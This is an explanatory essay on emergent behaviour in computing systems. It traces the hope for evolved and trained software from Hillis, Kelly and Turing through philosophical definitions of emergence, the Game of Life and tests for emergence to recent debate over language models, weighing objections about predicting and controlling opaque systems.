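# Emergent behaviour in complex information-processing systems, and the hope that it outgrows what designers can specify

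## The argument and where it came from

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts, without anyone having written it into them. Water molecules form snowflakes, and ants that each react only to their surroundings keep a colony running. Some engineers and scientists hope to use emergence in computers. They think people need not design a complicated machine in detail, but can instead set up a great many simple parts, keep whatever performs well, and use the result even if no expert can follow how it works. Supporters expect useful behaviour to keep arising this way, to grow more complex than anything a designer could write down, and to free people from tedious work. Critics reply that behaviour nobody specified is hard to predict and control.

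The computer scientist Danny Hillis gave the hope a concrete form in the early 1990s. He had led the group that built the Connection Machine, an early computer with 64,000 processors working in parallel. *Out of Control* (Kelly, 1994), a popular book about machines that resemble living systems, reports his view that people know only two ways to make extremely complicated things, engineering and evolution, and that evolution will make the more complex ones. Hillis proposed to evolve the software that flies an aeroplane. Many programs would compete to steer the plane while parasitic programs tried to crash it, so any program that survived would have withstood thousands of adversaries dedicated to finding its faults. Hillis told Kelly that he would rather fly on a plane running such software than on one running software he had written himself.

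Part of the case for this was the size of modern programs. Kelly's example is the long-distance telephone companies' call-routing software, which had about 2 million lines of code. Three faulty lines had caused a rash of outages. Nobody could test such a program thoroughly, and much larger ones were coming. In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), Hillis also objects to ordinary engineering methods. To build a thinking machine with them, a team would assign the vision box to one group and the grammar box to another, each group would divide its box into smaller boxes, and everyone would agree in advance on how the boxes connect. He guesses that this would take three hundred years. He also doubts that a brain divides up so neatly, since the parts of living things interact in ways that cut across any such hierarchy.

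### Evolution inside a computer

The proposal relies on evolutionary algorithms. John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan created the first genetic algorithms, the best-known kind, in the 1960s, according to Discover magazine. Hillis explains the procedure with a program that puts words into alphabetical order. The computer generates a hundred million random sequences of instructions, runs them all, and scores each by how close it came to the right order. Practically all of them fail, but one may get two words the right way round. The computer saves the best 10 per cent and deletes the rest. It then pairs the survivors, swaps sections of code between them to make new programs, adds a few random changes (mutations), and scores the new generation in the same way. Each generation takes a few milliseconds, so the computer can run a very long lineage in a few minutes or hours.

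The programmer in this procedure specifies what the program should achieve, but not how. Hillis got sorting programs that were more efficient than any he could have written by hand, and he could not explain how they worked.

The parasites have a technical purpose too. In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, Hillis describes all possible programs as a landscape in which height stands for a program's score. Evolution mostly moves uphill, so it can get stuck on a small hill, where every small change makes the program worse, even though a far better program sits on a mountain some distance away. When Hillis let the test cases evolve along with the sorting programs, the tests came to exploit whatever flaw a fairly good program still had. That lowered the hill by reducing the program's score, and forced the program to move on. In the aircraft proposal,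 the programs that try to crash the plane serve the same purpose as these tests.

Kelly drew a general conclusion from Hillis and from others who were breeding software at the time: people who use evolution give up control, including the precision and predictability that engineers pride themselves on, and in return gain the power to produce things they could not have planned. He expected that the evolved flight software would be a tangle of code that nobody understood, perhaps more than half of it superfluous, but that it would work flawlessly. In 1994 that last claim was a prediction, based on experiments with programs that sort lists, a task that anyone can state exactly and check in a moment.

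### Six premises

Written out in steps, the argument that runs through this literature has six premises.

1. Many simple parts, each following its own rules, can together produce behaviour found in none of them.
2. This behaviour can exceed the specification, which is whatever the designers stated in advance, whether they stated how the system works or only what it should achieve.
3. A system of this kind can work although experts cannot at present explain its mechanism in detail. Such a system is an opaque design.
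4. Selection makes the behaviour useful. A selection process is any procedure that keeps the variants or adjustments that score better, and the score is the measure that the process improves.
5. The complexity of the behaviour will keep growing.
6. The behaviour will relieve people of tedious work.

Premises 1 to 4 are claims about what can happen, and a single good example is strong evidence for each of them. Premises 5 and 6 are forecasts. Somebody could accept that evolution in a computer once produced an ingenious and inexplicable sorting program and still deny that such programs will become ever more complex, or that they will reduce anyone's drudgery.

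Hillis argued for continued growth. In *Close to the Singularity* he observes that engineers already used programs they did not fully understand to design faster computers, and that faster computers would speed up this process, which therefore feeds on itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had speculated in the 1940s that above a certain level of complexity, machines could build machines more complicated than themselves. *Out of Control* makes a similar claim under the heading "Boundless", that a swarm can build its own scaffolding and then build further on that. Both passages describe a feedback loop, but neither gives a reason why it should not run into diminishing returns, as many feedback loops do.

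Hillis's aircraft proposal offered relief from tedium. He wanted to spend his time making better parasites instead of spending countless hours writing code and checking it for errors. Somebody would evidently still have to decide what counts as a crash and what else the software must never do.

### Two objections

The objection from prediction uses the argument's own premises. If nobody specified the behaviour and nobody can explain the mechanism, then people know how the system behaves in the situations they have tried and have to guess about the rest. Kelly acknowledges this in *Out of Control*, where he lists "nonpredictable" and "nonunderstandable" among the drawbacks of swarm systems and remarks that emergent novelty is great fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in air traffic control.

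The objection from control concerns what people can do about behaviour they dislike. Kelly recounts that when a student asked the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman how to be sure an evolving system would not create something unwanted, Kauffman answered that you can't. Kelly adds that people who breed software can describe what they want narrowly enough to select for it, but they often don't know what they don't want, and when they do know, the list is too long to be practical. Selection relies on a score that covers only what somebody thought to measure, so it does not constrain the system's other behaviour.

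One of the two objections can hold without the other. Astronomers can predict eclipses but cannot prevent them. A shepherd, to use Kelly's own comparison, has a fair degree of control over a flock without knowing where any one sheep will step next, because he knows that sheep run from dogs. So a supporter of emergence who concedes that detailed prediction is impossible can still argue that control is possible, but needs to show that there is a means of control comparable to the sheepdog.

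Kelly advised using "clockware" for jobs that demand supreme control, swarm systems for jobs that demand supreme adaptability, and some mixture of the two for most tasks. This advice is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for evolved flight software, since flying an airliner seems to demand supreme control.

In *Close to the Singularity*, Hillis concedes that it may seem frightening to let an evolved program fly a plane when nobody knows how it works. But he argues that human pilots are the product of a very similar process, nobody knows how they work either, and people have great confidence in them. He says he has less confidence in the aeroplane, which many clever engineers designed very precisely. The comparison shows that the lack of an explanation is not a decisive objection by itself, since people already trust their lives to pilots whose workings nobody can explain. But passengers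 trust pilots because earlier generations of pilots left a long record, and because people know how to anticipate human lapses. A newly evolved program has no such record, and its mistakes may not resemble those of any human.

Other scientists questioned whether the enthusiasm was justified, rather than whether the methods were safe. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell works on evolutionary methods herself and expected biologically inspired approaches to be the future of computation. But in her review of Kelly's book, Mitchell (1995) called its view of networks mystical. She objected that it left readers with the impression that life appears by magic once enough simple parts have enough connections, when the purpose of science is to find the mechanism. She thought the methods were promising but unproven, and she feared a repeat of the early boasts about artificial intelligence that had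 ended in disappointment. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* contains the narrower criticism that genetic algorithms are a superb tool for open-ended exploration but have no special advantage in deliberate, long-term design, which is what people ordinarily mean by engineering. If that is right, flight software was an odd example to choose to show their strengths.

### Turing's child machine and Hillis's warning

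The idea is much older than the Connection Machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how anyone might program a computer to converse so well that a questioner could not reliably tell it from a person. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which he hoped would need rather little mechanism, and then educating it.

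Turing expected the search for a good child machine to take trial and error, and he compared it to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than nature, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. He described educating a machine built so that a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward signal makes them more likely to recur. He noted that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore also wanted a language in which the teacher could give orders.

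Turing accepted that a learning machine would be opaque. Its teacher, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do. Earlier in the paper he explicitly allowed for machines that work but whose makers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods. He also expected learned behaviour to be fallible, since a process that gave a completely certain result could never be unlearned. The 1950 paper therefore already contains the third premise and a mild form of the objection from prediction. Turing admitted that his evidence was thin. He had taught one small child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a real success.

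By the 1980s researchers could run large networks of simulated neurons, and some hoped that a network would spontaneously begin to think once it reached a critical mass of connected neurons. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, Hillis (1988) calls this idea seductive because it would let people construct intelligence without first understanding it. But he rejects it as a practical approach, pointing out that the concept of emergence gives no guidance on how to build such a system and no insight into why it would work.

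He claimed instead that a little understanding can go a long way. One of his examples was the flow of fluids. Physicists had known the governing equations for almost a century but could solve them only in a few simple cases. Yet a computer can fill a hexagonal grid with imaginary particles that all have the same mass and speed and bounce off one another like billiard balls, and the simulation will produce whirlpools and turbulence that match those of real fluids. The particles are nothing like real molecules, but the simulation works because it conserves energy and the number of particles. It took physicists who knew a lot about fluids to see that those were the features to keep. His other example was his own evolved sorting programs. He admitted that if the simulation had failed to produce working programs, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

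Hillis did not expect such a process to produce a complete intelligence. In the parable that gives the essay its title, apes imitate one another's sounds, the catchier "songs" spread and begin to carry information, and human intelligence grows from the partnership of ape and song. An artificial system would be the equivalent of the ape alone. People would then have to fill it with human knowledge, which would be tricky, much like bringing up a child, and the result would be susceptible to bad ideas as well as good ones. He called the scheme a dream and said he was driven more by hope than by the probability of success.

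### From networks to language models and agents

The machines that have since come closest to the dream are neural networks. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection carries a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its output is

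f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is one more adjustable number and f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns every negative total into zero. No single unit does anything of interest.

Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (an error called the loss), and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing it with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Training is thus a selection process like evolution, except that it works on one network rather than a population and follows the slope of the loss instead of relying on chance for its changes.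 It also resembles the work of Turing's experimenter, who traces a weakness and corrects it, except that the correction is pure arithmetic and nobody needs to understand it.

A language model is a large neural network that developers train on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. In a second stage, post-training, developers have people or other programs score the model's replies, then adjust the weights to make replies like the higher-scoring ones more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts,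 recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute intermediate steps before they answer, and less from making models larger.

An AI agent is a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight. Typically its core is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or a limit stops it.

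*Out of Control* recalls a brief period when researchers imagined that rational intelligence would assemble itself in a large enough field of connected neurons, a dream that vanished as soon as they tried it. Size later turned out to matter a great deal. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that relatively simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks with more computation and data, which had seemed very unlikely when he and his colleagues first noticed it around 2019. Hillis was still right to reject the idea that intelligence would assemble itself, because a huge network with random weights produces only noise until it is trained, and language models are trained on a vast amount of text written by people. His two-part scheme of an emergent substrate filled with human knowledge roughly describes the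 outcome, although the builders needed, if anything, even less theory than he expected.

In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, also from 2016, Hillis remarked that people still adjusted by hand how many layers a network had and how its parts connected, and suggested leaving that to simulated evolution as well. He thought the result might be an artificial intelligence that nobody quite understands, and that it might not even be possible to understand it, if understanding means telling a story of causes and effects.

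Present models are already opaque. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) contrasts them with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another. Amodei borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the general layout of the network, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but they cannot predict the exact mechanisms that emerge. Amodei, whose company sells such models, counts this among their dangers because people who cannot see the mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out.

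## What "emergent" means

Writers in this debate use "emergent" to make at least three claims. Some mean only that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Others mean that nobody can work out what the whole will do without running it. A few mean that the behaviour does not follow from the parts at all, so that even a perfect calculator with complete information could not deduce it. The argument for emergent machines does not depend on this last claim, and would be very hard to defend if it did.

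### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson wrote the best-known defence of the idea that large collections behave in ways of their own, *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, including minds and bodies, as he thought nearly all active scientists do without question. But he denied that being able to trace everything back to simple laws means that scientists can start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He concluded that psychology is not applied biology and that biology is not applied chemistry.

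His own field was the physics of large numbers of interacting particles, where the theory of "broken symmetry" describes how a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. For example, the laws that govern iron atoms are the same in every direction, yet in an iron magnet vast numbers of atoms line up along one direction. A physicist can then describe the magnet by the strength and direction of that alignment, without tracking each atom.

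Reconstruction could fail because the calculation is too long or because the result doesn't follow from the laws. Philosophers have separate names for these possibilities.

### Strong and weak emergence

The philosopher David Chalmers defines the more radical possibility in his 2002 workshop paper *Varieties of Emergence*. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. The idea goes back at least to the British philosopher C. D. Broad. According to *Emergent Properties*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broad held in 1925 that nobody could deduce the characteristic properties of some wholes even from the most complete knowledge of their parts, studied separately or in other combinations.

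Chalmers thinks facts about consciousness are the only clear case of high-level facts that nobody could deduce from physical facts, even in principle. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains apparently still could not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to this one in which nobody is conscious. If these arguments are right, nature must contain additional basic laws that connect physical states with conscious ones. Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence for other facts of this kind.

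Mark Bedau, a philosopher who works on artificial life, doubts that the strong notion is useful to science. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls it "uncomfortably like magic", because the whole would have causal powers that do not come from combining the powers of its parts. He also noticed that its defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers, most of them about twenty-five years old by then, which suggests that the notion was producing little new research.

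Bedau proposed a weaker notion. Suppose a system has many parts, and D is the rule by which the state of each part changes from one moment to the next. A property P of the whole system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside, including chance events. To simulate is to apply D to all the parts, step by step, to see whether P appears.

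Most of traditional physics works differently. A formula gives the height of a thrown ball after three seconds without calculating its height at every moment in between. In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls this a "short-cut" derivation. A property that has one is not weakly emergent, even if no one has found the short cut. Discovering it would change people's beliefs about whether the property is weakly emergent, but not the property itself. For a weakly emergent property, even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps.

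Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for phenomena that are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. On that definition weak emergence depends partly on what people expect, whereas Bedau wants it to be a fact about the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that a notion defined by what people can derive can only be about knowledge. Bedau replies that whether a derivation exists is a formal matter, like whether a proof exists. But he concedes that in most cases nobody has proved that no short cut exists, so a claim of weak emergence normally depends on the empirical evidence that people have looked for one and failed.

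The mildest sense is what Bedau calls nominal emergence. A property is nominally emergent if the whole has it and the parts are not the kind of thing that could have it. For example, water is fluid, but a single water molecule cannot be. Emergence in this sense is almost trivial because, as Chalmers remarks, filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that none of their parts have.

The first premise of the argument, that simple parts can together produce behaviour found in none of them, needs little more than nominal emergence. The second, that behaviour can exceed what the designers stated, is supported by weak emergence, which explains how somebody can write every rule of a system and still learn something by running it. Neither premise requires strong emergence, which in a computer would mean that some large arrangement of circuits made the circuits depart from the physical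 laws that govern them. Even Hillis's inexplicable sorting programs followed their instructions exactly, and anyone with the same program and input could have reproduced every step. None of the six premises depends on whether a machine could be conscious.

### A glider, step by step

The standard illustration of all this is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It is not a game in the usual sense, because nobody plays after choosing the starting position. It takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all cells change at the same moment according to two rules:

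- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

The glider is a pattern of five living cells. Here is the same patch of the grid at five successive moments, with # for a living cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
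. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the topmost living cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have only one living neighbour, so they die. The other three living cells have two or three living neighbours and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours and come alive, one directly above the left end of the row and one directly below its middle. That gives the pattern at step 1. Each of the next three changes also has two deaths and two births. In the second change, one cell dies from having too few living neighbours and another because it has four. In the third, two die from having too few, and in the fourth, one dies from having too few and one from having too many. At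 step 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further to the right.

No cell has moved, and the rules contain nothing about motion. Yet on an otherwise empty grid the shape will travel diagonally for ever.

The glider is clearly emergent in the nominal sense, since a cell that can only switch on and off cannot travel. Chalmers uses gliders as his example of weak emergence without strong emergence, because they are unexpected to somebody who knows only the rules but follow from the rules and the starting position. By Bedau's definition, however, the path of a lone glider does not qualify as weakly emergent, because there is a short cut for predicting it. As the four steps above show, the glider moves one cell down and one cell right every four steps, so after 1,000 steps it will have moved 250 cells in each direction.

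Whether a glider will appear at all does qualify as emergent. If living cells are scattered at random over part of the grid, in general nobody can tell whether they will soon produce a glider except by running the game. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in all directions. It settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells, although it looks as if it might grow for ever. As far as Bedau knows, people could find that out only by watching.

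If "emergent" means unexpected, the glider is no longer emergent to people who have read about the Game of Life. It is still emergent in the nominal sense, because it travels although the cells do not. Bedau's sense also doesn't depend on expectations. Thousands of people know the final size of the R pentomino, but only because somebody ran the simulation.

Weak emergence still allows some prediction. Bedau changed the rules so that a living cell survives only if it has exactly three living neighbours, and found that every starting position quickly shrank to a few small patterns that stayed still or blinked. When he required exactly two living neighbours for both birth and survival, almost every starting position grew into a spreading, disorderly mass. Anyone can now confidently predict the general outcome under either rule, but they still have to run the simulation to learn exactly which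 cells will be alive after a given number of steps.

### A test based on surprise

By the late 1990s, researchers in artificial life, who build computer programs and robots that behave somewhat like living things, were using the word "emergent" so freely that three of them proposed a test to certify emergence. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère observe in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999) that when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer looks for the error, but when a society of simulated creatures does so, researchers may simply report "emergent behaviour". Their test has three clauses and assumes a designer and an observer, who may be the same person.

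1. *Design.* The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
2. *Observation.* The observer knows the design fully, but describes what the running system does as a whole in another language, L2.
3. *Surprise.* The causal link between the interactions in L1 and the behaviour in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

People are easily surprised, so the third clause depends on how long the surprise lasts, that is, on how hard it is to see how the design produces the behaviour. One simulated ant that passes the test turns left or right depending on the colour of the cell it enters, and changes that colour as it goes. After many thousands of moves, it starts building a straight "highway" of repeating pattern. A robot with one routine that seeks walls and another that avoids obstacles fails the test, although its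 inventor had called its wall-following emergent. Anyone who knows the two routines can see that the robot will travel along the wall.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, apply the same ideas to two imaginary robots in an office building. The first is a mail cart that follows a line painted on the floor. The client states in L2 that the cart should visit certain areas on every round, never get stuck, and leave people enough room. The engineer's L1 is the layout of the painted track. The two languages differ, but elementary geometry and experience with such carts let the engineer know what the cart will do on a given track. The cart therefore fails the third clause of the test for emergence, which requires surprise. Ronald and Sipper call this condition "unsurprise" and regard it as the goal of classical engineering.

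The company's president is so pleased that he orders a robot to collect the paper and empty cans that researchers leave on their office floors, which he assumes is a similar job. The engineer evolves this robot, using a selection process that scores performance in L2 terms. L1 now consists of sensor readings and motor commands. In tests the robot follows strange paths but removes 72 per cent of the rubbish it finds, and everybody is satisfied. But the engineer can offer only partial descriptions and educated guesses about how the sensors and motors produce this result. If the client wants the robot to work in another building, the engineer can only evolve it again there.

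The collector passes the test, and its design is opaque. Ronald and Sipper call the engineer's state of mind "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning one's own surprise party. He expects the robot to work and its behaviour to stay within known bounds, but he is amazed again whenever he thinks about why it works.

In the remaining category, "surprising surprise", the observer is completely taken aback. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, associate it with the hope of creating entirely new forms of life, where it would be welcome, but in engineering it is almost always bad news. Their invented example is a neural network that recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory and 2.3 per cent on its first day at the entrance to city hall. The engineer works out that the lighting is different but cannot explain the failure in terms of neurons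 and weights, so he can only retrain the network on the spot. The example shows a weakness in the idea of bounded surprise, because an engineer can think he knows the bounds, as this one did before the network went to city hall, and be wrong.

The test's drawback is that surprise is a fact about the observer, not the system. Two engineers could disagree about whether the same robot is emergent, and the robot could stop being emergent once somebody explained it to them. Bedau sets the test aside as subjective for this reason, but Ronald and colleagues accept the consequence. In one example, each simulated bird follows three simple rules: it keeps its distance from nearby birds, matches their direction and stays close to them. Together the birds form a flock that parts around an obstacle and reunites. Ronald and colleagues think this was a clear case of emergence when it was new in 1987, but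 say it may no longer pass the test because the technique has become so common in computer graphics.

This verdict on the flock fits badly with their own third clause. An animator can use the technique every day without understanding why the rules produce a flock. The rubbish collector shows that expecting a behaviour is different from being able to explain it. A better test would drop surprise and ask whether the observer can explain the link. That test would still depend on the observer, but for some purposes it should. The third premise of the argument is about what experts can currently explain, so a test that refers to experts suits it well. Bedau's definition is better for claims about what a system does regardless of who is observing it.

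Ronald and Sipper sensibly concluded that the use of an emergent technique in a product should prompt a strict review of how the company tested it. Engineers trust classical methods because they know the limits within which the theory holds, and emergent methods come without such limits.

### Whether the word explains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, made a more fundamental complaint in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He objects to treating "intelligence is emergent" as an explanation in itself, though he accepts saying that a phenomenon emerges from a specific process if the speaker then describes the process. Someone who accepts that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions, yet may feel that their curiosity has been satisfied. Nearly everything above the level of elementary particles is emergent in this loose sense.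 Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word "emergent", or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence conveys any less.

Much of this is right. Hillis and Mitchell, both sympathetic to emergent methods, had already made similar complaints. Ronald and colleagues warned that calling a behaviour emergent should not become an excuse for not explaining it.

The best reply is that the word is meant to classify systems, not to explain them. A doctor who calls a disease hereditary hasn't explained it, but has said where to look and which treatments are unlikely to help. Similarly, calling a property weakly emergent means that studying the parts separately won't reveal it and that no formula will replace the simulation, so anyone who wants to know what the system does has to run it. This is a substantive claim, which anyone could refute by finding a shortcut. Bedau also points out that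 people can discover laws about emergent properties by observation. For example, someone could run the Game of Life from many random starting positions and count how often a glider soon appears. The result would be a small statistical law that also holds for new random positions.

This reply justifies keeping the word "emergent", but it gives little support to the hope that useful behaviour will simply emerge. Classifying behaviour as emergent gives no reason to expect it to be useful, and most patterns in the Game of Life are useless. In the argument for emergent machines, the reason to expect useful behaviour has to come from selection.

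### A simpler description that does real work

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a system shows emergence only if its organisation allows a new and shorter description that predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details, so an unexpected result is not enough. (Mitchell is the computer scientist who had criticised Kelly's book thirty years earlier.) Their model case is fluids. A full description of the molecules in a liquid would list the position and momentum of every one. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, which physicists call coarse-grained, and still predicts how the liquid will flow. The change to the new organisation may be sudden, but it does not have to be.

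The glider meets this standard very well. Anyone who knows its position, its direction and which of its four phases it is in can ignore the individual cells. The growth of the R pentomino does not seem to meet it, since nobody has a shorter description that predicts where the growth will end. So Bedau's definition and this one disagree about both patterns. Bedau looks for the absence of a short cut from the parts to the whole, while Krakauer and colleagues look for simple regularities in the whole. Both can be present, as in Bedau's altered versions of the game, where the overall outcome follows a simple law but the exact pattern requires a simulation.

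The difference matters in practice. Krakauer and colleagues value high-level descriptions partly because people can use them to control and design systems. Kelly's shepherd has such a description, since he knows that sheep run from dogs and doesn't need to know how a sheep's nerves work. A machine that was emergent only in Bedau's sense might give its owners no comparable description to work with.

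Language models raise a further difficulty. In a fluid, complex behaviour comes from simple components that nobody has adjusted individually, which Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" emergence. A language model, like a brain or an economy, takes in a great deal of structure from a complex environment, and training adjusts each of its weights separately. An impressive ability in such a "knowledge-in" system may simply reflect what went in. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into the model.

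In work on language models, an emergent ability usually means one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Researchers dispute whether these abilities really appear suddenly. For Krakauer and colleagues, resolving that dispute would do little to settle whether the abilities are emergent. A program may fail completely until its programmer adds the last missing piece and then work perfectly, and nobody would call that emergence. It is also not enough that a model can do something its developers did not train it for, because the training text may have contained similar examples. To establish emergence, researchers have to find a simplified model inside the network that the network uses.

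Researchers found one candidate in a small network they had trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had formed an internal representation of the board, although its training data contained no boards. Krakauer and colleagues take this candidate seriously but consider it uncertain. Another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, which would make it much less of a simplification. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network relies on the representation to choose legal moves. Overall, they conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is provocative but incomplete. Their criterion concerns internal structure, so higher test scores alone cannot make the evidence complete.

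They are more sceptical about claims that language models have emergent intelligence. By intelligence they mean solving many problems with a few compact ideas that transfer easily between fields, as when physicists use the same inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator has many abilities but no intelligence in this sense, and they think language models have at best shown emergent capability. One can question a definition that requires economy, since someone who wants a tedious job done may not care how economically the machine does it. But economy affects how far anyone can trust the machine with a new job. If a model relied on a compact internal rule, an expert who found the rule could work out what the model would do in untried situations, whereas if it relied on an enormous collection of special cases, people would have to test those situations one at a time.

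## What it means for behaviour to exceed its specification

The premise that a system's behaviour can exceed its specification could mean any of three things:

- The designers did not write the mechanism down.
- They could not have written it down in practice, given the time and knowledge that people have.
- No description of the system is shorter than the system itself.

A behaviour may be missing from the designer's instructions, impossible to predict without running the system, or impossible to describe briefly, and each can be true without the others. Nobody told the robot with wall-seeking and obstacle-avoiding routines to travel along walls, but any programmer could easily have written that instruction. Nobody could have drawn the final debris of the R pentomino in Conway's Game of Life without running the game, yet two rules, a starting pattern of five cells and the number of generations,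 1,103, describe it completely. A list of twenty coin tosses usually has no description shorter than itself, although anyone can write it down.

Designers who state only a goal leave the mechanism unwritten on purpose. Whether the goal captures what they wanted is a separate problem.

### Von Neumann on visual analogy

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture given in September 1948, von Neumann considered whether part of a brain might be the simplest description of what it does. He started from a theorem about idealised neurons, each of which fires if it receives enough exciting signals and no inhibiting signal. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a finite network of these neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. So nobody could describe a mental feat completely and then claim that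 no mechanism could perform it.

The theorem only helps people who already have the description, and von Neumann doubted that they could always get one. It is easy to explain how an organism might recognise a triangle with straight sides, but the explanation gets longer as it covers triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their sides and triangles that are only patches of shading. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of visual analogy, his term for seeing that two things look alike. He thought there was no basis for saying whether a definition of analogy in general would take thousands of volumes, millions, or an impractical number. Listing the connections of the visual brain might be the simplest way to say what visual analogy is, and the only practical one.

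He offered this as a possibility, without proof, and he conflated what people can manage ("only practical") with which descriptions exist at all ("simplest").

Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, quotes a remark that a person who sorts things into classes often does not know the basis of his own classification, because it is "too complex to be specified explicitly". Burck adds that a researcher who wants a machine to simulate human behaviour must still specify it. Training has since removed that requirement, because a neural network can learn to recognise triangles without anyone stating what a triangle is.

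The computers of von Neumann's day had between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of elements. He thought it unlikely that anyone could build much more complex machines without a very advanced theory of automata and information. The builders of large neural networks seem to have proved him wrong.

### Only what was put in

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the opposite view in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of computers in general, their behaviour never really exceeds what people put into them. The view still has defenders. An essay in The American Scholar argues that computers are valuable precisely because they cannot think. They let people do the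 thinking and preserve the results in a form that a machine can execute.

Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper. He reported that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. Critics might attribute such surprises to him rather than to the machine. But he thought that people who deny that machines can surprise anyone tend to assume, wrongly, that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were so, nobody would need to work anything out. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they were taught, or out of following well-known general principles.

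In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejects the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. His main example was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing machine rates each possible move with a formula that gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces won and freedom to move. The IBM program also stopped from time to time to work out which weights would have fitted the won games in its record better than the lost ones, then played on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

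Wiener conceded that the list of factors was rigid, and that people may in principle eventually be able to understand any machine they make. But machines work so much faster than people that people may not understand a machine until long after it has finished its task.

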